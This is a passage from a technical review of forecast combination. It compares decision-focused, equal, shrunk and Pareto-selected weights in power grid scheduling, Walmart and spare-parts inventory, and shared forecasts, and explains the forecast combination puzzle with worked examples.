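The headline saving of 1.8% therefore depends heavily on the weight that the error-based method happened to produce. A weight of 0.453 instead of 0.483 would have cut the saving to about 0.5%. The results are also too uneven to show which version of progressive hedging is best. Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth suspect that relaxed station choices did best because the algorithm is guaranteed to find the optimum of a convex problem, but the $1,793 difference between the two slower versions is much smaller than the jumps between neighbouring weights.

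With only two providers, a simple check would be to calculate the cost at each weight on a fine grid, using the operator's real scheduling procedure. If costs were low across a range of weights, one in the middle would be a safer choice than the cheapest one. Repeating the calculation for another year would show whether costs stay low across the same range.

### Training on the wrong decision model

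Decision-focused weights also depend on an accurate description of the decision. To save time, some earlier work left out the limits on how much power each line can carry. Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth left these limits out during training, then tested the weights on the full grid. As the table shows, both versions of the weights cost more than equal weights, though less than relying on either provider alone. They explain that ignoring congestion favoured provider 2, which tended to underestimate hour-to-hour changes in wind output.

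The two-station example shows how this can happen. Suppose the training model ignores a line limit, so the operator appears able to import any missing power for $110 per MWh. Leaving the second station off on day 1 then seems to cost $1,100, less than the $1,300 for starting it. Weights above 0.67 look best, with an average cost of $550 a day. But the line is actually full and the operator must buy emergency power at $200 per MWh, so these weights cost an average of $1,000 a day, compared with $650 for equal weights.

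Errors in prices can have the same effect. In this example, the best weights change abruptly when the price of emergency power passes $130, because starting the station is cheaper on day 1 only above that price. The price of a supply cut is especially uncertain, since it stands for the harm to customers. Accuracy-based weights avoid this risk because they don't use the decision model. Before using decision-focused weights, an operator should test them on the most detailed model available and with several plausible prices.

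### Other recent approaches

Cui, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Wisdom*, avoid most of the nested problem by averaging actions instead of forecasts. They calculate a newsvendor's order with several methods, then choose the weights that give the lowest cost on data left out of those calculations. The newsvendor's cost is convex in the order, and the combined order $\sum_jw_ja_j$ is linear in the weights, so the cost is also convex in the weights and easy to minimise. They report lower costs than the individual methods in simulations and on real data. In the simulations, the gains were largest when the demand models were misspecified.

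They also allow weights below 0 or above 1, which can help when every model errs in the same direction. In the earlier example with N(100, 10²) and N(90, 20²), the models led to orders of 116.4 and 122.9 units when the ideal was 132.9. Weights of −1.54 and 2.54 would give the ideal order. Such extreme weights also magnify any estimation error, so the limits placed on them matter. Like Kato's method, this one is less useful for yes-or-no choices such as starting a station.

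Another approach keeps the learning and the decision separate. Guo, Jiang and Shen, in *From Stacked Predictions to Decisions*, use the models' forecasts as inputs to a second model, which predicts the outcome. They use that model's past errors to represent the remaining uncertainty and choose the action with the lowest expected cost. For example, if the second model predicts 100 MW and its past errors were −10, 0 and 15 MW, the possible outcomes are 90, 100 and 115 MW. The second model can learn when each forecast is useful, and training it doesn't require differentiating through the decision.

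Grid operators also need forecasts for many places at once. When two wind farms each have a 10% chance of being calm, the chance that both are calm is 1% if they are independent and 10% if they are always calm together. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Scenario Generation and Selection for Efficient and Robust Grid Dispatch*, criticise earlier decision-focused methods, including combinations, for modelling each series separately and so missing the links between them. They trained single models to generate joint scenarios for the whole grid, which reduced operating costs by 0.80% to 2.02% compared with training for accuracy. This reduction is similar in size to the 1.8% from the unit commitment study, but it comes from training a single model better rather than from better weights.

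The same forecast may also serve several companies with different costs. Wen and Pinson (2025), in *Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets*, consider a manager who sells power for several wind farms, each with its own forecast. Maximising total profit could leave some owners worse off, so Wen and Pinson choose the combination that maximises the product of the owners' gains over trading alone. For example, a combination that adds $5,000 and $4,000 to two owners' profits would be chosen over one that adds $10,000 and $1,000, because the product is larger even though the total is smaller. In their experiments, every owner's profit increased. Part of the gain may come from trading together, because one farm's surplus can offset another's shortfall whatever forecast the manager uses.

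## What if the decision-maker has several goals, as in stock control?

A stock manager wants little unsold stock, few missed sales and an accurate forecast, but weights that help with one goal can harm another. The newsvendor's total cost combines the first two goals. But its unit costs are often rough estimates, and the manager may need the same forecast for other plans, such as staffing, that depend on more than one quantile.

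### Why the cost moves in steps

Stock control often concerns items that rarely sell. In the Walmart data discussed below, about 60% of the daily sales figures are zero. Demand comes in whole units, so the order must also be a whole number. The manager orders the smallest number for which the pooled probability of demand at or below it reaches the critical ratio $\alpha$:

$$a^*(w)=\min\Big\{a\in\{0,1,2,\dots\}:\ \sum_j w_jF_j(a)\ge\alpha\Big\}.$$

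Suppose an unsold spare part costs 1 and a missed sale costs 4, so that $\alpha=0.8$. Under model 1, the chance of no demand is 0.85 and the chance of demand for at most one unit is 0.95. Under model 2, these chances are 0.45 and 0.65, and the chance of demand for at most two units is 0.85. If model 1 has weight $w$, the pooled chance of no demand is $0.45+0.4w$, which reaches 0.8 at $w=0.875$. The pooled chance of demand for at most one unit is $0.65+0.3w$, which reaches 0.8 at $w=0.5$. The next table gives the results for ten days, of which six have no demand, three have demand for one unit and one has demand for three.

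| Weight on model 1 | Order | Unsold units per day | Missed sales per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 to 0.875 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.875 or more | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

As with the two power stations, the cost is flat between jumps, so researchers use search heuristics, which only need the cost at each point they try. In particle swarm optimisation, many candidate sets of weights move at once, each drawn towards its own best point so far and the best point found by the whole group. The method does not guarantee finding the weights with the lowest cost. The CRPS is easier to minimise because it is a smooth quadratic function of the weights, even for counts, where it is a sum over whole numbers that inventory researchers call the DRPS. In this example it is lowest at $w=0.52$.

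### A weighted sum or a Pareto set

A decision-maker with several goals can decide in advance how much each one matters and minimise the weighted sum. Waychal, Laha and Sinha (2024) use this approach to build the user's preferences into a combination of point forecasts in *An adaptive multi-objective optimal forecast combination*. They applied the method to four inventory goals with five forecasting methods, and then to part of the Walmart data with 13 methods and four statistical goals.

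The alternative is to find all the sensible compromises first and let the manager choose among them. Suppose three sets of weights give these averages:

| Weights | Unsold units | Missed sales |
|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 10 |
| Q | 50 | 4 |
| R | 55 | 6 |

One set of weights Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Q dominates R because it leaves less stock and misses fewer sales. Neither P nor Q dominates the other. The Pareto set contains every option that no other option dominates, which here means P and Q. The manager can ignore R regardless of how much each goal matters to them.

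In their 2026 study, Wang and colleagues prefer this approach because the manager sees the trade-offs before choosing, and because a weighted sum can miss some of them. Suppose a fourth set of weights, S, results in 41 unsold units and 7.2 missed sales. No other option dominates it. But P is cheaper than S if a missed sale costs less than about 3.9 times as much as an unsold unit, and Q is cheaper than S if a missed sale costs more than about 2.8 times as much. At least one of these conditions always holds, so no weighted sum selects S. Including S is an advantage of the Pareto set only if the manager's goals have no fixed prices, because a manager who pays a constant amount per unsold unit and per missed sale should never choose S.

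With thousands of products, nobody can choose an option for each one by hand. The ideal-point rule rescales each goal so that the best value in the Pareto set is 0 and the worst is 1, and picks the option closest to the point where every goal is 0. P becomes (0, 1) and Q becomes (1, 0), both at a distance of 1. S becomes (0.55, 0.53), at a distance of $\sqrt{0.55^2+0.53^2}=0.77$, so the rule picks S.

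Wang and colleagues also try a performance index. For each goal, they divide the best value by the option's own value, and the option's lowest ratio is its index. For S, the ratios are $30/41=0.73$ and $4/7.2=0.56$, so its index is 0.56. The index is 0.40 for P and 0.60 for Q, so Q is the best option by this rule.

The ideal-point rule also depends on the extremes. If the search finds one more option with 130 unsold units and 3.9 missed sales, the stock scale stretches and the rule switches from S to Q, although S and Q are unchanged.

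### Nine models of Walmart sales

Wang, Kang and Petropoulos (2023), in *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand*, tested weights fitted to cost on 28,903 daily series, each for one product in one Walmart store. They combined nine models, ranging from bootstraps, which resample past sales, to a neural network. They fitted the weights on 28 days of sales and tested them on the next 28. The table shows total cost divided by total sales when an unsold unit costs 1.

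| Weights | Missed sale costs 4 | Missed sale costs 9 | Missed sale costs 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to cost | 1.517 | 2.146 | 2.826 |
| Equal | 1.522 | 2.168 | 2.863 |
| Fitted to the log score | 1.534 | 2.178 | 2.860 |
| Fitted to the CRPS | 1.550 | 2.194 | 2.909 |
| Fitted to the censored score for high demand | 1.675 | 2.464 | 3.266 |
| *Cheapest single model* | 1.551 | 2.174 | 2.891 |

The cost-fitted weights gave the lowest cost every time, but saved only 0.3%, 1.0% and 1.3% compared with equal weights. The tail-focused weights cost 10% to 14% more than equal weights, even though high quantiles determine the orders. A likely reason is the shortage of data, since these weights focused on demand above the forecast's 90% quantile, which sales would exceed on only about three of the 28 days.

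Equal weights also did well on accuracy, with an average log score penalty of 1.71, compared with 1.79 for the weights fitted to that score and 2.21 for the weights fitted to the highest missed-sale cost. Wang and colleagues conclude that the simple average is the most robust choice across accuracy and stock control. They also note that at a service target of 95%, the cost-fitted weights reduced cost by holding less stock but missed the target.

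### Adding accuracy as a second goal

Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same 28,903 series but only four models, of which two were bootstraps and two assumed a Poisson or negative binomial distribution. They fitted the weights to 56 days and again tested them on 28. One Pareto search balanced the CRPS against cost, and another balanced the CRPS, unsold stock and missed sales. Both searches used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the least dominated candidates and recombines them, and the ideal-point rule then made the final choice.

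| Weights | Cost, ratio 4 | Cost, ratio 9 | Cost, ratio 19 | CRPS, ratio 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 65.6 | 93.9 | 124.5 | 1.19 |
| Fitted to the CRPS | 65.5 | 93.9 | 124.9 | 1.16 |
| Fitted to cost | 65.2 | 92.3 | 121.6 | 1.75 |
| Pareto, CRPS and cost | 65.4 | 92.4 | 122.3 | 1.14 |
| Pareto, CRPS, stock and missed sales | 65.8 | 92.5 | 121.9 | 1.12 |
| *Poisson model alone* | 64.6 | 93.9 | 129.1 | 1.13 |

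The ratio is the cost of a missed sale divided by the cost of an unsold unit. Compared with equal weights, the cost-fitted weights saved 0.7% at a ratio of 4, 1.8% at 9 and 2.4% at 19. At the lowest ratio, the Poisson model alone cost less than every combination. At the highest, it cost nearly 4% more than equal weights because it led to too little stock.

At the highest ratio, the saving came from leaving less unsold stock. Cost-fitted weights left 15% less than equal weights but missed 33% more sales. A shop that has promised its customers a certain level of service might reasonably prefer equal weights.

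Cost-fitted weights also produced poor distributions. Their CRPS was 1.75, whereas the worst of the four models scored 1.34 on its own. For a single product, a pool can never score worse than its worst member, so the search must often have favoured the least accurate model for that product. The cost depends on only one quantile, so it doesn't penalise errors elsewhere in the distribution.

Adding accuracy as a goal removed this problem and barely raised costs. At a ratio of 19, the search with three goals cost only 0.2% more than the cost-fitted weights and had the best CRPS in the table. This matches the earlier results for solar trading and grid scheduling, which came from a weighted sum of cost and the CRPS. The 2026 study did not test such a sum, so it is unclear whether the Pareto search improves on that simpler method.

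Both Pareto searches had a better CRPS on the test days than the weights fitted to the CRPS alone, although those weights should have the best CRPS on the days used for fitting. This suggests that 56 days are too few to fit accurate weights for one product, and that a second goal may help by making the weights less sensitive to chance.

Wang and colleagues rely more on average ranks across the CRPS, cost, stock and missed sales, where the Pareto methods do well. Averaging ranks favours compromises, since a method that comes third on everything beats one that comes first on two measures and last on the others. It also counts cost twice, because cost is made up of unsold stock and missed sales.

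### Wrong prices and other selection rules

The 2026 study also checked what happens if the manager has misjudged the cost of a missed sale by 10% or 20%. The orders stay the same, but their cost changes. The ranking of the methods by cost stayed broadly stable, but the size of the saving varied. At an assumed ratio of 19, the cost-fitted weights saved 4.3% compared with equal weights if missed sales really cost 20% less, and only 0.6% if they cost 20% more. Extending the calculation shows that the saving disappears at a true ratio of about 24, just above the range that Wang and colleagues tested. Anyone using cost-fitted weights for a critical item should therefore test missed-sale costs well above their best guess.

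The choice of selection rule made little difference to cost, since both rules gave costs within 1% of the average over the Pareto set in every case. The ideal-point rule beat the performance index on 9 of 12 measures in the three-goal search, but on only 5 of 12 in the two-goal search. With two goals, the performance index led to costs of 92.1 and 121.4 at the two higher ratios, slightly below those of the weights fitted to cost alone. Wang and colleagues nevertheless used the ideal-point rule throughout because it was more consistent. They compared the rules on the same 28 test days they used to compare the methods, so the results on those days may slightly overstate how well the ideal-point rule performs.

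### Spare parts for the Royal Air Force

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 5,000 aircraft parts with 84 months of demand each. They used 72 months to build the forecasts, six to fit the weights and six to test them. They had no real prices, so they assumed the same three ratios.

| Method | Cost, ratio 4 | Cost, ratio 9 | Cost, ratio 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 35.5 | 73.1 | 132.7 |
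| Fitted to the CRPS | 36.2 | 73.8 | 132.5 |
| Fitted to cost | 32.2 | 72.4 | 135.9 |
| Pareto, CRPS and cost | 33.9 | 72.7 | 134.4 |
| Pareto, CRPS, stock and missed sales | 34.1 | 72.5 | 134.2 |
| *Cheapest single model* | 30.8 | 70.9 | 135.1 |

Here the pattern is reversed. Cost-fitted weights saved 9.2% compared with equal weights at the lowest ratio and 1.0% at the middle one, but cost 2.4% more at the highest. Six months is very little data for estimating a 95% quantile, which demand should exceed in only one month in twenty. For most parts, the months used for fitting would include no such demand, and the search would favour models that lead to lower stock levels.

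The large saving at the lowest ratio is also less impressive than it looks. The cheapest single model, a bootstrap, held almost no stock. If a part is needed in fewer than one month in five, the 80% quantile of its monthly demand is zero, so the newsvendor rule is not to stock it. Cost-fitted weights also led to less stock, cutting unsold stock by 71% while raising missed demand by 8%. An air force that cannot fly an aircraft without the part would probably put a much higher price on a shortage than this ratio implies.

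Neither study reports a significance test for these differences in cost, and the two Walmart experiments share the same final 28 days. Both studies also treat each period separately, whereas in practice stock left over from one period is available in the next.

### When many users share one forecast

A manager can choose from a Pareto set because the goals belong to one organisation. But a weather service publishes one forecast for farmers, airlines and power companies, and does not know most of their costs. Weights that minimise the CRPS work well on average across a broad group of users, but may work badly for some of them. Another approach is to seek a guarantee for every user.

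Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, prove one for yes-or-no events. Suppose there are $J$ models and $M$ users, and user $m$ judges forecasts by a proper loss $\ell_m$. A single combined forecast $p_t$ can satisfy

$$\sum_{t}\ell_m(p_t,y_t)\ \le\ \sum_{t}\ell_m(p_{j,t},y_t)+\frac{\log(JM)}{\eta_m}\qquad\text{for every model } j \text{ and user } m.$$

The constant $\eta_m$ depends on the curvature of the user's loss and is 1 for the log score penalty and 2 for squared error. With 15 models, the earlier limit on how much more a log-score user can lose than the best model rises from 2.7 to 3.4 with two users and to 9.6 with a thousand.

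Let $R_{j,m}$ be the combined forecast's total loss so far minus model $j$'s, both measured by user $m$'s loss function. Before each event, the algorithm chooses a forecast for which the average of $e^{\eta_mR_{j,m}}$ over all model-user pairs cannot rise, whatever happens. Such a forecast exists because the losses are proper and curved enough. The average starts at 1, so no single term can exceed $JM$, and taking logarithms gives the bound $R_{j,m}\le \ln(JM)/\eta_m$. The bound does not cover all-or-nothing decisions such as booking the delivery van, because their loss jumps at a threshold.

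Kleinberg and colleagues cover those decisions in *U-Calibration* (2023), but with a weaker standard of comparison: the best constant forecast, such as a permanent 30% chance of rain, rather than the best model. They show that one series of forecasts can give every user with bounded losses an average regret, measured against that standard, that shrinks to zero. Calibrated forecasts are enough for this but not necessary, and dropping full calibration allows faster learning, with total regret growing like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ periods.

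Earlier algorithms that protected every user left those with easier problems with higher regret. Under squared error, forecasting the past frequency of the event keeps regret near $\log T$. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the earlier algorithms miss this rate because they add too much random noise early on. Even if the event never happens, one of them forecasts it with certainty at least 12% of the time in the early rounds. The paper's new algorithm centres the noise on the past frequency and shrinks it over time. It achieves roughly the $\sqrt T$ rate for all bounded proper losses and the $\log T$ rate for smooth ones. Over 10,000 periods, $\sqrt T$ is 100 and $\log T$ is about 9, before constants.

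A constant forecast is a weak benchmark for anyone who already has several models, and research on omniprediction uses stronger ones. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) defines omniprediction as building a single predictor that, for every user in a class, has a loss no worse than that of any benchmark in a chosen family. If the benchmarks are the available models, the shared forecast must do at least as well for each user as the model that is best for that user. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) addresses this problem for arbitrary bounded utilities and yes-or-no outcomes.

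Users who can see the separate models may do better still by combining them for their own decision. In *Model Ensembling for Constrained Optimization*, Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2024) start with the rule of following whichever model predicts the highest payoff from its own recommended action. This rule alone favours over-optimistic models, which was also the worry with BPDS. They therefore correct each model until its payoff forecasts are right on average in the cases where the rule selects it. If a model predicts an 8% return whenever it is selected but the actual return averages 5%, the correction subtracts 3 percentage points, and the rule then compares the models again. For payoffs that are linear in the outcomes, the final combination does at least as well on average as any of the corrected models, up to a small error.

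Separate forecasts can also contain information that no linear pool preserves. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two calibrated forecasters of rain. Here, they forecast the chance of a busy week at the shop instead.

| | First third of weeks | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
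| Actual share of busy weeks | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The last row follows from calibration alone. Model 2 forecasts 2/3 only in the first third, so two thirds of those weeks must be busy. Model 1 forecasts 1/3 over the first two thirds, so one third of those weeks must be busy, which leaves no busy weeks in the middle third. Yet every linear pool gives weeks in the middle third a 1/3 chance of being busy, because both models do. That is above the van's threshold of 0.3, so a manager who sees only the pool books the van every week, at £60 a week, while one who sees both forecasts skips it in the middle third and pays £40 a week on average.

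Usually, several sets of probabilities are consistent with the calibrated forecasts. Guo and colleagues then use linear programming to find the decision rule with the highest guaranteed payoff across all of them. If the forecasts are exactly calibrated, this guaranteed payoff is at least as high as the payoff from the best rule based on one forecaster. A user who also observes outcomes can instead learn the best action for each combination of forecasts, but this takes much more data. Three models that each use ten probability levels produce 1,000 combinations.

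## Why are equal weights hard to beat?

Equal weights ignore everything a forecaster has learned about the models, yet they often produce better forecasts than weights estimated from past data. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* still treated it as open in January 2026. In *Combining Forecasts* (2025), Elliott and Liao examined all 6,648 groups of three members of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters who had forecast real GDP for more than 40 of the same quarters. The estimated optimal weights necessarily beat the simple average on the data used to fit them, but on new data the average was more accurate in about half of the groups.

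### The trade-off with two forecasts

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the errors of two unbiased forecasts, and let $D$ be the variance of $e_1-e_2$, which measures how much the forecasts differ. If the first forecast has weight $w$, the variance of the combined error is

$$V(w)=V^*+D\,(w-w^*)^2,$$

where $w^*$ is the best weight and $V^*$ is the variance at that weight. Equal weights therefore add $D(\tfrac12-w^*)^2$ to the lowest possible variance.

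An estimated weight $\hat w$ also misses $w^*$, by an amount that depends on the sample. If it is right on average and independent of the new errors, it adds $D\,\mathrm{var}(\hat w)$, a term that Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues derive in *The forecast combination puzzle*. So estimation pays only if

$$\mathrm{var}(\hat w)<(\tfrac12-w^*)^2.$$

Estimating the weight amounts to regressing $e_2$ on $e_2-e_1$. With $T$ past periods, the slope has a variance of about $V^*/(TD)$, so estimation error raises the combined forecast's expected squared error by about $V^*/T$.

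Suppose two demand models have errors with standard deviations of 10 and 11 units and a correlation of 0.8. Then $D=45$, $w^*=0.73$ and $V^*=96.8$.

| | 20 weeks of data | 200 weeks of data |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the estimated weight | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Variance added by estimated weights | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Variance added by equal weights | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **Error variance, estimated weights** | 101.6 | 97.3 |
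| **Error variance, equal weights** | 99.3 | 99.3 |

With 20 weeks of data, the estimated combination is worse than equal weights and even worse than the first model alone, whose error variance is 100. Estimated and equal weights perform equally well at about 40 weeks.

Claeskens and colleagues simulated this trade-off with 30 observations. When the best weight was close to one half, estimating it raised the error variance by 3–4% compared with equal weights. When it was far from one half, estimating it lowered the variance by up to about 15%. A simpler estimate that ignores the correlation between the errors raised the variance by only about 1% in the first case and kept most of the reduction in the second. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, had also attributed the puzzle to estimation error and supported leaving the correlations out.

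With $J$ models there are $J-1$ weights to estimate, and the loss from estimation error rises to about $V^*(J-1)/T$, but the possible gain over equal weights need not rise with it. Elliott and Liao generated random sets of forecasts with equal error variances and no negative correlations, a pattern they took from the survey data. With seven forecasts and 100 observations, the loss from estimation error is about 6%, and nearly all the possible gains were smaller than that. With 200 observations the loss is 3%, and 90% of the gains were still smaller. Decision-focused weights gained at most 2.4% over equal weights in grid scheduling and in the Walmart studies, which is small enough for estimation error to eliminate.

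The extra loss from estimating weights also depends on how ambitious the target is. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) compares the smallest extra loss that any method can guarantee for two goals. This loss is on the order of $\log J/T$ for matching the best single model, and $J\log(1+T/J)/T$ for matching the best mix when $T$ is larger than $J^2$. With five models ($J=5$) and 100 periods ($T=100$), these are 0.016 and 0.152 before constants, so the extra loss is nearly ten times as large for the best mix. This favors Gibbs weights, which target only the best single model, unless a mix would be much better.

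Qian and colleagues add that published comparisons make the simple average look better than it is. Researchers usually screen out poor models first, so roughly equal weights suit the models that remain, and they have little reason to draw attention to the simple average when it does badly. Including a poor or redundant model can substantially change the simple average's performance.

### Fitting the models first and the weights second

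Frazier and colleagues trace the puzzle to the order in which forecasters fit things. Let $\theta_j$ be the parameters of model $j$. The standard procedure has two steps:

1. Choose each $\theta_j$ to give model $j$ the best average score on its own.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and choose the weights that give the pool the best average score.

The pool's expected score peaks at the best weights, so its slope there is zero. A small error $\delta$ in the weights therefore lowers the expected score only in proportion to $\delta^2$. Weights estimated from $T$ observations typically miss by something like $1/\sqrt T$, so the loss is of order $1/T$. The standard test multiplies the average difference in score by the square root of the number of test periods. If that number grows along with $T$, the result still shrinks to zero, and the test doesn't detect the loss.

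The test works reliably only if the two sets of weights differ by more than the order of $T^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, this is 0.18 for 1,000 observations, while the usual sampling error in a weight is 0.03. Frazier and colleagues derive corrected critical values for the test. In a simulation with 5,000 observations and a best weight slightly away from one half, the standard test on the log score never detected the difference, while the corrected test detected it 69% of the time.

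They prefer to choose the parameters and weights in one step to maximise the pool's score. Fitting the models as part of a pool lets each one specialise instead of having to cover every kind of outcome. The one-step pool therefore usually has a better expected score than any pool of separately fitted models, and this advantage does not shrink as the sample grows.

They tested this on daily S&P 500 returns with two volatility models, using 1990–2004 for fitting and 2005–2019 for testing. The average log score was 3.3481 with equal weights, 3.3459 with optimised weights and 3.3596 with the one-step pool. The test could not reject equal weights in favour of optimised ones ($p=0.83$), but clearly preferred the one-step pool to both. (Frazier and colleagues describe the three averages as training-period scores. They are more likely test-period scores, because optimised weights cannot lose to equal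 weights on the data used to fit them.)

This explains why studies so rarely find a significant difference, while estimation error explains why equal weights can win. A related large-sample result by Zischke and colleagues implies that estimating the weights adds no variability to a combination's measured performance. That result is compatible with the finding of Claeskens and colleagues, although Wang and colleagues describe the two as contradictory in their 2022 review. The penalty $V^*/T$ is too small to appear in a first-order large-sample analysis, but it matters with 20 observations.

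One-step fitting is not always possible, because a manager who buys forecasts or uses a survey cannot refit the models behind them. Even when refitting is possible, the guarantee holds only for large samples, and fitting dozens of parameters jointly to a noisy decision cost could make estimation error worse.

### How much data does a decision loss use?

A year of 250 trading days contains on average 2.5 losses beyond a correct 1% threshold. If days are independent, there is an 8% chance of seeing none in a year and an 11% chance of five or more, so even a perfect model can produce twice the expected number. Real losses cluster in turbulent periods, which makes the count even less reliable. For normally distributed returns, an estimate of the 1% quantile taken directly from past data has a standard error 3.7 times that of the mean, so matching the mean's precision would take about 14 times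 as many days.

The trade-off for squared error extends to other smooth losses. Let $M$ be the curvature of the expected loss at the best weight, and let $S$ be the variance, from period to period, of the slope of the loss at that weight. The extra losses are then approximately

$$\text{equal weights: }\ \tfrac12M(\tfrac12-w^*)^2,\qquad\qquad \text{estimated weights: }\ \frac{S}{2MT}.$$

In the earlier shop example, with models A and B and a critical ratio of 0.95, demand exceeds the order in 5% of the recorded weeks. The cost of a missed sale makes the slope 19 times as steep in those weeks as in the others, so they contribute 95% of $S$. The fitted weight therefore depends mostly on a few busy weeks, just as a fitted portfolio weight can depend on a few crash days.

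| How the shop sets the weights | Weight on A in the long run | Extra cost in the long run | Additional cost of estimation after $T$ weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.36 | none |
| Fitted to cost | 0.61 | 0 | about $92/T$ |
| Fitted to the CRPS | 0.59 | 0.01 | about $67/T$ |

Weights fitted to cost take about 260 weeks, or five years, to perform as well as equal weights, while weights fitted to the CRPS take about 200. The gap is wider for more extreme decisions. At a critical ratio of 0.99, a weight fitted to cost has about four times the variance of one fitted to the CRPS.

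But a focused score also ignores errors that do not affect the decision, and this can matter more than the extra noise. In this example, weights fitted to the log score settle at 0.24 and cost the shop about 2.1 extra per week, however long the record is. Weights fitted to cost are noisier but overtake them within two years. Beating equal weights takes longer here because they happen to be close to the best weights.

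These formulas assume a smooth loss with a single lowest point, so they do not apply to the delivery van or the power stations, where the cost is flat in some places and jumps in others. In those examples, the main risk is that the fitted weight is close to a jump, because slightly different forecasts next year could put the manager on the higher-cost side of it.

### Shrinking the weights

A forecaster can move estimated weights part of the way towards equal ones:

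$$w_j^{\text{shrunk}}=(1-\lambda)\,\hat w_j+\frac{\lambda}{J},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

For two models, the best amount of shrinkage is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\mathrm{var}(\hat w)}{\mathrm{var}(\hat w)+(\tfrac12-w^*)^2}.$$

In the example with error standard deviations of 10 and 11, $\lambda^*$ is 0.66 with 20 weeks of data and 0.17 with 200. With 20 weeks, shrinking by $\lambda^*$ reduces the added variance to 1.6, compared with 2.5 for equal weights and 4.8 for unshrunk weights. In practice $w^*$ is unknown, so the forecaster must choose $\lambda$ by judgement or by testing values on held-out data.

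Elliott and Liao simulated shrinkage with eight forecasts and 100 observations. They chose cases that are hard for the simple average, where some forecasts are near-duplicates and the best combination drops them and averages the rest. For these cases, they also proposed averaging every subset of at least three forecasts and keeping the average with the lowest past error. The table gives average squared errors.

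| Forecasts worth keeping, out of 8 | Equal weights | Estimated weights | Shrunk weights | Best past subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.552 | 1.480 | 1.527 | 1.405 |
| 5 | 1.228 | 1.237 | 1.217 | 1.208 |
| 7 | 1.117 | 1.191 | 1.116 | 1.171 |

Shrinkage matched or slightly beat equal weights in all three cases, but it missed much of the possible gain when only two forecasts were worth keeping. The subset method did much better in that case, although the design favours it because the best combination is always the average of a subset.

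Shrinkage can also aim at weights other than equal ones. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, start from prior weights $s_j$, which can reflect past performance, and adjust them for how far each current forecast $f_j$ lies from the centre of the group, $\bar f$. Their method solves

$$\min_w\ g\Big(\sum_j w_j^2\,(f_j-\bar f)^2\Big)+\lambda\,\Phi(w),\qquad w_j\ge0,\quad \sum_jw_j=1.$$

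The function $g$ is increasing, such as $g(x)=x$ or $g(x)=\log x$. The penalty $\Phi(w)$ is either $\sum_j(w_j-s_j)^2$ or the entropy penalty $\sum_js_j\log(1/w_j)$. The parameter $\lambda$ is positive, and larger values keep the weights closer to $s_j$.

For example, take the shop's original forecasts of 100, 120 and 90 units, with $g(x)=x$, the squared penalty and $\lambda=100$. If the prior weights are equal, the final weights are 0.59, 0.17 and 0.24, because the first forecast is closest to the group's mean of 103. If past results suggest prior weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the final weights are 0.53, 0.26 and 0.21.

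Su and colleagues report that the method beat their benchmarks on Walmart sales and on US macroeconomic survey forecasts. They also prove that, as the number of forecasters grows, its squared error falls at the same rate as the simple mean's. The extra flexibility therefore does not slow the improvement, but the proof does not show that the method beats the simple mean. The method also penalises forecasters who are far from the group, though they may have information that the others lack. Su and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the prior weights to correct it. The objective does not include a decision loss, though a manager could set $s_j$ from each model's past profits.

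### Using more information

Adding an accuracy score to the decision loss, as in the solar and wind tests, stabilises the weights in a similar way. If the objective is the decision loss plus $\kappa$ times the CRPS, its curvature is $M_L+\kappa M_C$, where $M_L$ and $M_C$ are the curvatures of the decision loss and the CRPS. The added curvature makes the fitted weights less sensitive to chance, but a large $\kappa$ also moves them towards the CRPS weights, which can increase the decision loss when both models err on the same side of the ideal order.

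The extra loss from estimating the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ as the window length $T$ grows, as long as the best weights stay the same. If they drift, old data pull the estimate towards weights that no longer suit the models.

A manager with many products can instead fit one set of weights to all of them:

$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\ \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}L\big(a_{i,t}^*(w),\,y_{i,t}\big),$$

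where $i$ is the product and $N$ is the number of products. If the slopes of the loss for different products have a correlation of $\rho$ within each period, the data are worth roughly $NT/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent periods. With 100 products, 56 days and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 510 days instead of 56. But common weights will be wrong for products that need different ones.

A compromise is to let the weights depend on features of each series, such as its trend or seasonality. Wang and colleagues describe a method of this kind that used 42 features to weight nine models and came second in the M4 forecasting competition, which had 100,000 series. The top three methods all learned across series. This evidence is about accuracy. The approach also needs a large and varied collection of series. It would be a natural next approach to test in stock control, where the Walmart studies fitted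 separate weights to each product from only 28 or 56 days of data.

### Limiting losses against a benchmark

Some forecasters care less about the average gain than about never doing much worse than their current forecast. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method designed for this purpose. It combines the forecasts of an existing model that nobody can retrain with two corrected versions of those forecasts. One correction stays fixed after training, and the other keeps adapting to recent errors.

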